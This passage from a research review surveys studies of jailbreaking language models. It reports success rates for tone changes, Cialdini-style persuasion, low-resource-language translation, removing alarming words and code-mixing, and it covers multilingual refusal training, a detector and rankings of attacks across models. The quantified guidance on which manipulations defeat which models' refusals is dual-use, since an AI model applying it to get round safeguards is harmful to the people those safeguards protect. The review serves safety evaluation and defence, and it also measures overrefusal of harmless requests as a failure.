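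The same judges scored every model, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9% and 81%. But part of the gap could reflect how often each model attempted the literary task rather than how often it gave dangerous help.

### Fear, curiosity and hostility

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested changes of tone that involve no stories or literary tasks. They put 512 harmful requests from three collections into 11 tones in two ways. The first used fixed templates to add a sentence or two around the unchanged request, and the second used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the request itself in the intended tone. Sixteen models, most of them open-weight, answered the requests, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply ethical or unethical.

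The table gives the results for the 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over the models. The last column counts only harmful replies to requests that hadn't produced one in their original wording.

| Tone | Harmful replies, % | New harmful replies, % |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Fearful | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Sad | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Flattering | 7.3 | 3.0 |
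| Pleading | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Angry | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Threatening | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Scolding | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Curiosity, fear and compassion worked about three to six times as often as the hostile tones. Pleading did little better than anger, so strong emotion alone wasn't enough. The same three tones worked most often on a second collection, MultiJail, but on the third, JailbreakHub, all 11 tones worked between 9.7% and 12.8% of the time.

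The study's headline figure, a rise of up to 57 points, is much larger than anything in this table. It comes from Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate on HarmBench rose from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with GPT-4.1's rewrites. Averaged over all 16 models, the rate for these rewrites was 36.1%, although no single tone exceeded 13.8%. The headline figures therefore almost certainly count a request as successful if any of the 11 tones worked, and Panda and Rai compared them with a single try at the original wording.

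The table is better evidence for the order of the tones than for how much any one of them raised compliance, because its figures may not be comparable with those for the original requests. The original HarmBench requests produced harmful replies 10.4% of the time, averaged over the models. If that figure is comparable with the table, only curiosity, fear and compassion made models less safe, by 2 to 3 points, and the other eight tones made them safer. On JailbreakHub, the same comparison would mean that every tone cut harmful replies by more than half, from 32%, which suggests that the two sets of figures use different denominators.

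Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the requests again in a neutral tone before the models saw them. On HarmBench, this lowered the average rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the original 10.4%, which fits their view that tone caused the rise. On JailbreakHub, the rate fell to 5.7%, far below the original 32%. The neutral rewrites there must have removed more than the added tone. JailbreakHub draws on jailbreak prompts that people had already used, so GPT-4.1 may have removed their existing tricks or softened the requests.

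### Persuasion with matched controls

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested seven principles of influence developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its coauthors. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance. Over 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and a harder request. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for help making six regulated substances. For each persuasion principle, they wrote a persuasive version and a control of similar length, tone and context. To test liking, for example, the persuasive version praised the model's earlier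 explanations, while the control only mentioned them. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control, % | Persuasive, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answers a milder request | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | The person asking is close to the user | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do this | 57 | 76 |
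| Authority | A famous expert is asking | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | Little time remains | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done some work first | 24 | 31 |
| All seven | | 35.3 | 51.3 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The controls closely match the persuasive versions, so the longer text and the setting can't explain the increases. The commitment principle needs an earlier exchange, so it falls outside the single-message changes compared here. Excluding it, average compliance rose from about 34% with the controls to 46% with the persuasive versions.

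The text surrounding a request can also matter more than the principle. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any principle, although the request was for the same kind of help in each. The published example of the commitment control is the bare question. If that example is typical, the bare question succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive versions for authority, unity, liking and reciprocity. In that case, adding a persuasive scene could make a model less likely to help than asking directly, even though the persuasive detail within the scene made it more likely to help. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of principles.

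The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, where a small push is most likely to have a visible effect. The rates of 35.3% and 51.3% therefore aren't a measure of how often these models help with drug-making in general. They also include partial help, in which the model named ingredients but held back quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked the automated ratings on 70 conversations and that all the requests were in English.

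Persuasion can also backfire. Two of the Wharton researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a tactic, and that they therefore had to make the time pressure less conspicuous. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the user claimed to work as a lawyer or for a supreme court. Paraphrasing the claim didn't remove the effect. The model Apertus refused 34 of 200 requests with one wording of the lawyer's claim and 57 with another, both far more than without any claim.

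The same technique can have opposite effects in different models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested making an extreme request, letting the model refuse, and then making a smaller request. The smaller requests, which were harmless but sensitive, asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. On public benchmark requests that the models had refused, the technique did not significantly increase any model's answer rate.

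### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

The leading explanation for why restyling works is that refusals depend partly on certain words. To see how a model could learn this, suppose that 50 of 1,000 training requests are harmful, and that an alarming word such as "steal" or "bomb" appears in 45 of the harmful requests and 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Then 70% of the requests with an alarming word are harmful (45 of 64), compared with 0.5% of those without one (5 of 936).

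A model that refused whenever a request contained an alarming word would respond correctly to 976 of the 1,000 requests, leaving few errors for training to fix. Because it relied on those words, it would refuse the harmless question about where to shoot a good photo and might answer a harmful request written as a polite letter or a theological dispute.

Standard test sets repeat the same alarming phrases, which makes the problem hard to see. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to another request in the set. They also found that removing alarming cues from such requests, while aiming to keep their intent, turned most refusals into harmful compliance in all ten models they tested. Because their rewrites changed the setting of many requests as well as the words, we can't tell from this result how much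 the words alone contribute.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of individual words. The researchers took harmful requests that five sizes of Qwen3.5 had refused and replaced the words that most strongly prompted refusals. Refusals then fell by 16 percentage points in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), 20 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 8 in the largest (27 billion). So individual words affect refusals, but these models still refused most of the requests after the replacements.

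The share of replies that a safety classifier rated harmful also changed little, by between −1.4 and +2.6 points, so most of the requests that were no longer refused did not get harmful answers. The models may have answered cautiously, or the new wording may have made the requests milder. Either way, counting only refusals would have overstated the danger.

In Panda and Rai's tests on HarmBench, the templates, which kept the harmful request word for word, had an average success rate of 19.8%, compared with 36.1% for the rewrites, which changed the request itself. Both figures appear to count a request as a success if any of 11 tones worked, so the number of tries doesn't explain the difference. New wording seems to add a good deal to the effect of tone, although GPT-4.1 may have changed the meaning of some requests when it rewrote them.

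Alarming words can't explain the Wharton results, because the persuasive prompt and its control asked for the same substance. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn social patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. They consider this the most plausible explanation but don't claim to have shown it. It fits well with what two of them told Dolan, that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured compliance, while a survey of AIs had no effect.

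Evidence from inside the models so far concerns grammar more than persuasion. *Mood Matters* used only conditional sentences to identify a pattern of activity in the model linked to refusal. Strengthening this pattern made the model refuse harmful requests in every grammatical form, whereas other changes to its activity led to refusal about 18% of the time. The model therefore seems to use the same refusal mechanism for all these forms, and wording may affect how strongly a request triggers it.

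### Are restyled requests vaguer and the answers less useful?

A rival explanation is that rewriting makes a request vaguer or milder, and the model gives an answer that looks harmful but is of little use. Some evidence supports this. In one example that Panda and Rai published as a successful attack, the request was about vulnerable skyscrapers. The model listed several famous buildings and said they probably had strong security, which would tell an attacker almost nothing. The judge only had to decide whether a reply was ethical, so its verdicts don't show whether the reply would help an attacker.

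Jordan's second experiment shows how easily a rewrite can remove a refusal by changing what the user asks for. He took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or a script, that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When he rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were answered on all four tries. About 29 would have been if the rewriting had made no difference.

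If a rewriting program accidentally turned a request for instructions into a request for an explanation, it would appear to have defeated a refusal. Jordan used only harmless and controversial requests for this experiment and didn't test paraphrases that still asked for usable material, so the result may not fully apply to dangerous requests.

Studies differ in whether they could detect such a change.

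| Study | Did it check that the original intent survived? | Did it check that the answer was useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, the judge compared each reply with the original request | Partly, the reply had to contain substantial content serving the request |
| Galisai and colleagues | No check reported | No separate check |
| Panda and Rai | Templates kept the request word for word, but they report no check of the rewrites | No |
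| Meincke and colleagues | Both versions asked for the same substance | Partly, the judge graded the amount of detail |
| Golchin and Wetter | Yes, the judge assessed replies against the original intent | Yes, the judge also rated how practical they were |

Panda and Rai compared their judge with two people on 400 replies to the original requests, so the check doesn't show how well the judge handled replies to restyled requests.

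The studies with better checks, including SORRY-Bench, still found large effects. In each round of testing, Golchin and Wetter's judge rated an average of at least 98% of the unsafe replies practical, so vagueness can't explain most of their result unless the judge was badly wrong about what is practical. That is possible, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the requests and judged the replies.

A detailed answer can also be wrong. Meincke and colleagues counted a reply as full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure with specific quantities, temperatures or yields, but a model can give precise numbers that are wrong. Only someone with the relevant expertise could tell, and a general-purpose judge may give a faulty procedure the same score as a working one.

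The rival explanation is hardest to rule out for the literary benchmark, which had the weakest checks. Galisai and colleagues could test it by giving a new judge the original request alongside each reply and asking whether the reply provides what the request asked for. They could also rewrite harmless requests in the same way, for example by turning a question about baking bread into a theological dispute. If their judges marked replies to these as unsafe too, some of the 55.75% would reflect the unusual form of the answers.

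## How much does the language of the request matter?

Translating a harmful request can make a model more or less likely to comply, depending on how well the model works in the language and whether it has learned to refuse in it. In 2023, translating requests into rarely used languages was one of the easiest ways to get past GPT-4's refusals. The effect is smaller in the recent open-weight models that researchers have tested. Safety training in many languages removes most of it, but makes some models refuse harmless requests more often.

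### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages and GPT-4's replies back into English. People then labelled each reply as compliance, refusal or unclear. The table shows some of the results, and its last column leaves out the unclear replies.

| Language | Complied, % | Refused, % | Unclear, % | Complied, % of clear replies |
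|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Chinese | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

The best-known figure from this study, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the first four languages. No single language exceeded 53%. The combined rate would have been 84% if the results in the four languages had been independent, so success in one language had little to do with success in another. Perhaps GPT-4 understood some requests in Zulu and different ones in Hmong.

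### Two opposite weaknesses

A model may understand a language without having learned to refuse harmful requests in it, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. A model that doesn't understand the language at all can look safe because it fails to follow the request. Such comprehension failures help explain why attacks in the same four languages rarely worked on the older open-weight models that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested.

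GPT-4 complied less often in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic, but only because two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. It refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. It complied with 86% of the requests it understood, so if it had understood them all and complied at the same rate, its compliance rate would have tripled. Better language skills can therefore make a model more dangerous if its safety training doesn't improve too. Differences in language skills and safety training may also explain why low-resource languages raised Gemma's compliance in SORRY-Bench and lowered Mistral's.

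Some of the unclear replies may have come from bad translations rather than from GPT-4's poor command of the languages. Yong and colleagues didn't investigate which was the cause, and they suggested repeating the test with requests written by native speakers.

GPT-4's 53% compliance rate in Zulu is a poor guide to how newer models behave. In a 2026 test of eight open-weight models, described below, compliance in Zulu ranged from 1.2% to 15.2%, although the requests and the judge differed from those in the GPT-4 test. Latif and colleagues found that translating requests lowered compliance in GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, but they tested five languages, none of which were among the four that most often got GPT-4 to comply.

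### Recent open-weight models in 44 languages

The broadest recent test is in *How I Aligned Your Model*, by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag of ETH Zurich. The October 2026 paper introduces MSafeTemp, a collection of more than a million requests for training and testing models. One part of the test uses 500 harmful requests in 44 languages, and another uses 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages.

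Each request has a main wording and two paraphrases in every language, and each wording comes in about five versions with different details. The table gives compliance rates in per cent for the 44-language test, measured before any extra safety training. The last two columns include English.

| Model | English | Average of 43 other languages | Main wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
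| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 6.3 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.1 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 4.3 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.4 |

With the main wording, rates ranged from 0.2% for Qwen to 11.7% for the larger Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages, with Olmo at 9.3%. Neuwinger and colleagues report that translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the originals in Gemma, Olmo and the two Apertus models, but the translated requests had also been rewritten. Compared with the rewritten English requests in the table, they succeeded 1.7 to 3.3 times as often, which is a better estimate of the effect of language.

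Llama complied with harmful requests more often in English than in the other languages, partly because it refused so much in some of them. In Dutch and Hungarian, it complied with 1.2% and 0.6% of harmful requests, but it also refused 50% and 47% of harmless ones, compared with 1.3% in English. These refusal rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time, but the gap between English and Dutch is still large.

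Olmo complied with the HarmBench requests more often in Greek (24.4%) and Latvian (23.8%) than in Zulu (15.2%), so refusals were not always weakest in the rarest languages.

In the 44-language test, paraphrases succeeded slightly more often than the main wording in all seven models, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. On HarmBench, they succeeded slightly less often in six of the seven. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because HarmBench requests are single direct sentences, which a paraphrase mostly restates. Requests in the 44-language test are longer and already use tricks to get past refusals, so a paraphrase can change the framing as well as the words.

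A model can have a low average rate of harmful help and still give it for many requests in some version. Each of the 500 requests had roughly 600 versions across languages, wordings and details. Among requests that Qwen refused in their original form, 18% got harmful help in at least one version. For Olmo, the figure was 93%.

### Training a model to refuse in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also used the collection to train models. They built the training set from 2,000 other harmful requests. Their method separates a request's sentence frame from the words that make it harmful. For example, the harmless request "How do I bake bread at home?" would become "How do I bake [food] at home?" A language model translates and paraphrases the frame, then fills the blank in the new language, and a second model checks the results.

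Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces a matching request that the model should answer. Because the harmful and harmless versions share the wording around the blanks, the model can't learn to refuse based on that wording alone. It could still learn to react to alarming words in the blanks. Another set uses groups, places and events that speakers of the language would know.

The training has two stages:

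1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy refusals of about 208,000 harmful requests and answers to about 201,000 harmless ones. The researchers mix these with 1.85 million ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities.
2. In direct preference optimisation, the partly trained model writes several replies to each safety request. When a harmful request has produced both a refusal and harmful help, training favours the refusal. When a request is harmless, training favours a helpful answer over a refusal.

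For Apertus 8B, the second stage used 58,272 pairs of replies, and 91% of them were for harmless requests. By then the model rarely complied with harmful requests, so most of those requests had no harmful reply to pair with a refusal. The second stage therefore mainly taught the model to stop refusing harmless requests.

The next table shows results on the HarmBench requests, averaged over the test languages and given in per cent.

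| Model | Harmful compliance: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Harmless requests refused: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

All four models complied with fewer harmful requests, and both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless ones. Olmo, by contrast, still refused about 10% of harmless requests in English, and its refusals of them in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. All four models also scored 7 to 16 points lower on a test of school maths.

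The training helped in languages it hadn't included. In 16 such languages, average compliance fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus 8B and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama, close to the results in the training languages. In Zulu, however, Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Training another copy on the English requests alone would show how much of the gain depends on having many languages in the data.

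Two other judges agreed only moderately with the main judge on which replies were harmful (kappa 0.40 and 0.46), mostly because the main judge was stricter about partial help. Their ratings still showed a large fall in harmful compliance between the original and fully trained versions of Apertus 8B and Llama.

### Persuasion in Indian languages

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested language and persuasion together in *IndicSafeEval*. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques, then translated the rewritten questions into Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi, producing 7,200 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as compliance. The table gives compliance rates in per cent, averaged over the six techniques.

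| Model | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.7 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 74.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 Nanda 10B | 26.1 | 68.3 | 37.7 | 23.2 |

Compared with asking the questions plainly, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 39.1 points in Qwen, 31.6 in Gemma and 11.0 in Llama 3.1. Llama's compliance had less room to rise because it already complied with about 58% of the plain questions in these languages. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, the same model complied with 21% of requests in Hindi and 31% in Bengali. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions, since Mondal and colleagues included topics such as financial advice and political lobbying, where an answer may do little harm.

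Some of the persuasive versions may also be milder than the originals. In several published examples, a question about how to do something illegal becomes one about how other people do it. The researchers checked a sample of 120 rewrites by hand and had native speakers check translations, but rewrites outside the sample could still be milder.

Compliance was lowest in Punjabi for all five models, which Mondal and colleagues attribute partly to weak language skills. Nanda, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English, fits this explanation because it complied much more often in Hindi than in the other three languages. But the judge classed 55% of its Punjabi replies as clear refusals, so nonsense replies can't fully explain its low compliance in Punjabi. Testing it on harmless Punjabi requests would show whether it refuses any request it can't process well.

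A further experiment used Punjabi requests about illegal activity. When the researchers told the model to answer in English, compliance rose from 68.89% to 82.22%, or from 124 to 148 of 180 requests (30 questions, each with six techniques). The model was apparently Gemma 3 4B, which had the same 68.89% rate for this category in the main test.

The result suggests that the model understood many Punjabi requests that it couldn't answer well in Punjabi. A low compliance rate can therefore reflect the model's difficulty writing a language as well as its difficulty reading it. The added instruction might also have made the model more compliant regardless of the language it specified. An equally firm instruction to answer in Punjabi would test this.

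### Mixed languages and detectors trained on English

Mixing languages within a request can weaken refusals while leaving most of the text easy to read. Aswal and Jaiswal found this when they replaced some words of their English scenarios with Hindi written in Latin letters. The weakening looks more like a gap in safety training than a failure to understand the request.

A separate detector could catch translated requests that the model fails to refuse. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The detector uses software that turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers and is designed to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, even in different languages. It compares a new request with every stored prompt and blocks the request if the closest match is similar enough.

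In one test of a detector for unsafe requests, the type of request mattered far more than its language. The test used English requests and Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations, with the threshold set to block at most 1% of safe requests. The detector caught 92% of unsafe English requests in a collection of standard jailbreak prompts and 79% to 88% of the translated ones. On a more varied collection, it caught only 3% in English and 5% to 6% in the other languages.

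Using the detector as a filter reduced successful attacks by an average of 96% on one collection and 19% on the most varied one. The 96% reduction probably depended on a looser threshold, because at the strict threshold the detector caught only about a quarter of the unsafe requests in that collection. In one reported setting, it caught 98% of the collection's unsafe English requests but also blocked 80% of the safe ones.

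## Does one ranking hold for every model and every kind of harm?

No single ranking of changes holds for every model. In most tests, persuasion ranks near the top and encodings near the bottom, but the order of translation and changes of style varies from one model to another. The worst of the milder changes, such as plain paraphrase, also differs by model. The request matters too, because a wording that undoes the refusal of one harmful request often has no effect on another.

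### How closely two models agree

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The table ranks four families of changes for two models, using SORRY-Bench results from Xie and colleagues. Each figure is the average percentage-point change in compliance across all the changes in a family, with all five languages counted together.

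| Family | GPT-4o | Rank | Llama 3 70B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +59.6 | 1 | +36.2 | 1 |
| Writing style | +9.5 | 2 | +6.2 | 3 |
| Language | +0.2 | 3 | +18.8 | 2 |
| Encoding | −5.5 | 4 | −33.8 | 4 |

Four families make six pairs. The two models disagree only about style and language, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

On its own, that figure is weak evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of four items agree at least this well one time in six. The full set of eight models is more convincing, because persuasion ranks first and encoding last in all of them. Style ranks above language in GPT-4o, Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, and below it in the other four, so any two models have a tau of either 1 or 0.67.

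Models can share a ranking for different reasons. Changing the language ranks low for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat because they struggled with low-resource languages, but for GPT-4o because it refused about as often in every language tested.

Individual changes can also differ from their family's average. Role play, which counts as a writing style, raised compliance in Mistral and OpenChat more than any persuasion technique did. Two of the four codes raised GPT-4o's compliance more than writing styles did on average. The change that most increases a model's compliance may therefore come from outside the family that ranks first.

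Encodings again produced the least compliance among the newer commercial models that Latif and colleagues tested with the same changes. The top of the ranking was less stable, since GPT-5.5 complied slightly more often with restyled requests than with persuasive ones.

### Mild changes with no common order

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the same type of change is the most dangerous for every model. They sent 370 harmful requests in five forms to five models, none of which is current. The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance.

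| Model | Plain English | Paraphrase | Chinese | English with Chinese phrases | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

Only 6 of the 20 comparisons with plain English were statistically significant after correction, and five of those were falls in harmful compliance. The only significant rise was in GPT-4o-mini when requests were translated into Chinese. The same translation roughly halved harmful compliance in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Indirect questions cut DeepSeek-V3's rate by almost two thirds but left GPT-4o-mini's about the same.

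The tests had little power to detect differences of a few points, so small gaps in the table, such as the one between GPT-4o's 6.2% and 7.0%, can't support a ranking either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in Chinese also depend on what researchers count. The model refused 71.4% of requests in English and 58.6% in Chinese, so counting only refusals would make it look less safe in Chinese. But harmful compliance also fell in Chinese, which means many more replies neither refused nor gave usable help. The 256-token limit may have cut off some of these replies before any harmful detail appeared.

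These results don't contradict the ranking in SORRY-Bench. Zhou and colleagues didn't test encodings or persuasion, and they made three of their four changes with the same translation software. Their results show only that the five models don't share one ranking of mild changes to wording and language.

### Different forms undo refusals of different requests

A change can undo some refusals even when the model's overall compliance rate stays the same or falls. The next table shows this for the same five models, with all figures in percentages. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers applied the same changes to 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a public collection.

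| Model | Harmful compliance, plain English | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Safe in plain English, harmful in another form | Harmless request answered in plain English, refused in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
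| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The union rate exceeded the rate for the worst single form by 3.3 points in GPT-4o-mini and by 12.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other three models in between. Every change lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance rate, yet 48 of the 370 requests got no harmful help in plain English but did in some other form.

Zhou and colleagues report that the confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in all five models, but this is weak evidence because a union rate can never be lower than the rate for any one form. Their noise floor is better evidence. It was zero in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so chance variation in the replies is unlikely to explain the gap in those two models. They didn't measure it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. The noise floor came from plain English requests, so it can't rule out judging errors that occur only with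 other forms.

Two further checks support the result. When the researchers left out changed requests that no longer seemed to ask for the same thing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. The shared translation software also can't account for the whole effect, because the indirect questions, the only change made without it, drew harmful help for some requests the models had handled safely in plain English. These were 4.6% of all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

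Zhou and colleagues also calculated how many forms a tester would need. On average, testing with one of the five forms, picked at random, found 53% of the requests that got harmful help in at least one form. Testing with two forms found 73%, three found 85% and four found 93%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms. If testers added persuasion, for example, they could find many more such requests, and three of the original forms would then cover a smaller share.

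Changing the form also made models refuse between 6% and 18% of the harmless requests after answering the plain version. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new compliance with harmful requests. The changes seem to have made the models less consistent in both directions, though the harmless and harmful requests cover different topics, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

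### What the user asks for

If the same change works on some requests but not others, the kind of harm may matter more than the kind of change. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, found some evidence for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Heverin started with requests the models had refused, including ones for ransom notes and malicious code, and wrote 25 versions of each. Some versions gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, while others changed the amount of detail, added limits or made the request more abstract.

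Heverin hand-labelled 1,625 GPT-4o replies to versions of 65 base requests. GPT-4o gave partial or full help in 4.4% of the replies, but 18 of the 65 requests got some help in at least one version. GPT-4.1 gave help in 5.3% of its 1,649 replies, and 21 of its 66 requests got help at least once. The type of material requested made a clear difference.

| Material requested | GPT-4o, gave some help, % | GPT-4.1, gave some help, % |
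|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Code that records keystrokes | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Other or mixed | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Malware code | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The type of change had a much weaker effect. Heverin measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It starts from chi-squared (χ²), a standard measure of how far a table of counts departs from what chance would produce. For five types of change, three possible outcomes and n replies,

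V = √(χ² ÷ 2n) = √(20.48 ÷ 3,250) ≈ 0.079

for GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 0.088.

It is plausible that the material matters more than the wording, but Heverin measures them differently, giving a V for the wording and percentages for the material. V can be low even when a small group has a high percentage. The groups may be very small, since each request had 25 versions and the 16% and 24% for ransomware text could come from four and six versions of a single request. Heverin reports that the pattern held in an analysis that accounted for versions sharing a request, but also describes the study as exploratory.

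The five types of change are also fairly alike. None is a translation or an encoding, and two of them can make the request milder by asking for less detail. The study is evidence that the material matters more than the choice between similar rewordings, but it is weaker evidence that the material matters more than the choice between very different changes, such as persuasion and Base64.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test covering more kinds of harm in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then in versions made with 11 known attacks. They counted a reply as unsafe if it gave usable help or, in most categories, if it treated the harm as acceptable. The table shows seven of the categories.

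| Category | Unsafe replies to plain requests, % | Unsafe replies under attack, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6 | 16.7 | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7 | 17.9 | +14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9 | 20.5 | +11.6 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2 | 14.8 | +9.6 |
| Hate | 17.7 | 21.8 | +4.1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1 | 16.1 | +2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.3 | 17.7 | −2.6 |

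The attacks nearly removed the differences between categories. Plain requests about violent crime almost always got a safe reply, but under attack they got unsafe replies about as often as requests in the other categories. Violent crime's unsafe rate rose more partly because a category that starts with more safe replies has more that can become unsafe. The rates for plain requests are also rough, since the 1.6% unsafe rate for violent crime is only three replies out of 192.

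In Galisai and colleagues' restyling benchmark, compliance also rose in every category. Compliance with the rewritten requests was highest for advice about elections (69%), followed by non-violent crimes (66%), defamation (62%) and violent crimes (60%). The judges were told to mark doubtful replies unsafe, which may have raised all of these figures.

Both sets of results average over several attacks within each category. They show that changes of form affect many kinds of harm, but they can't show whether the changes rank differently for, say, fraud and weapons. To find out, researchers would have to rank the same changes separately within each category, with far more than 24 requests in each.

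### Models trained on the same data

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that two models can have different weak points even when their data and safety training are the same.

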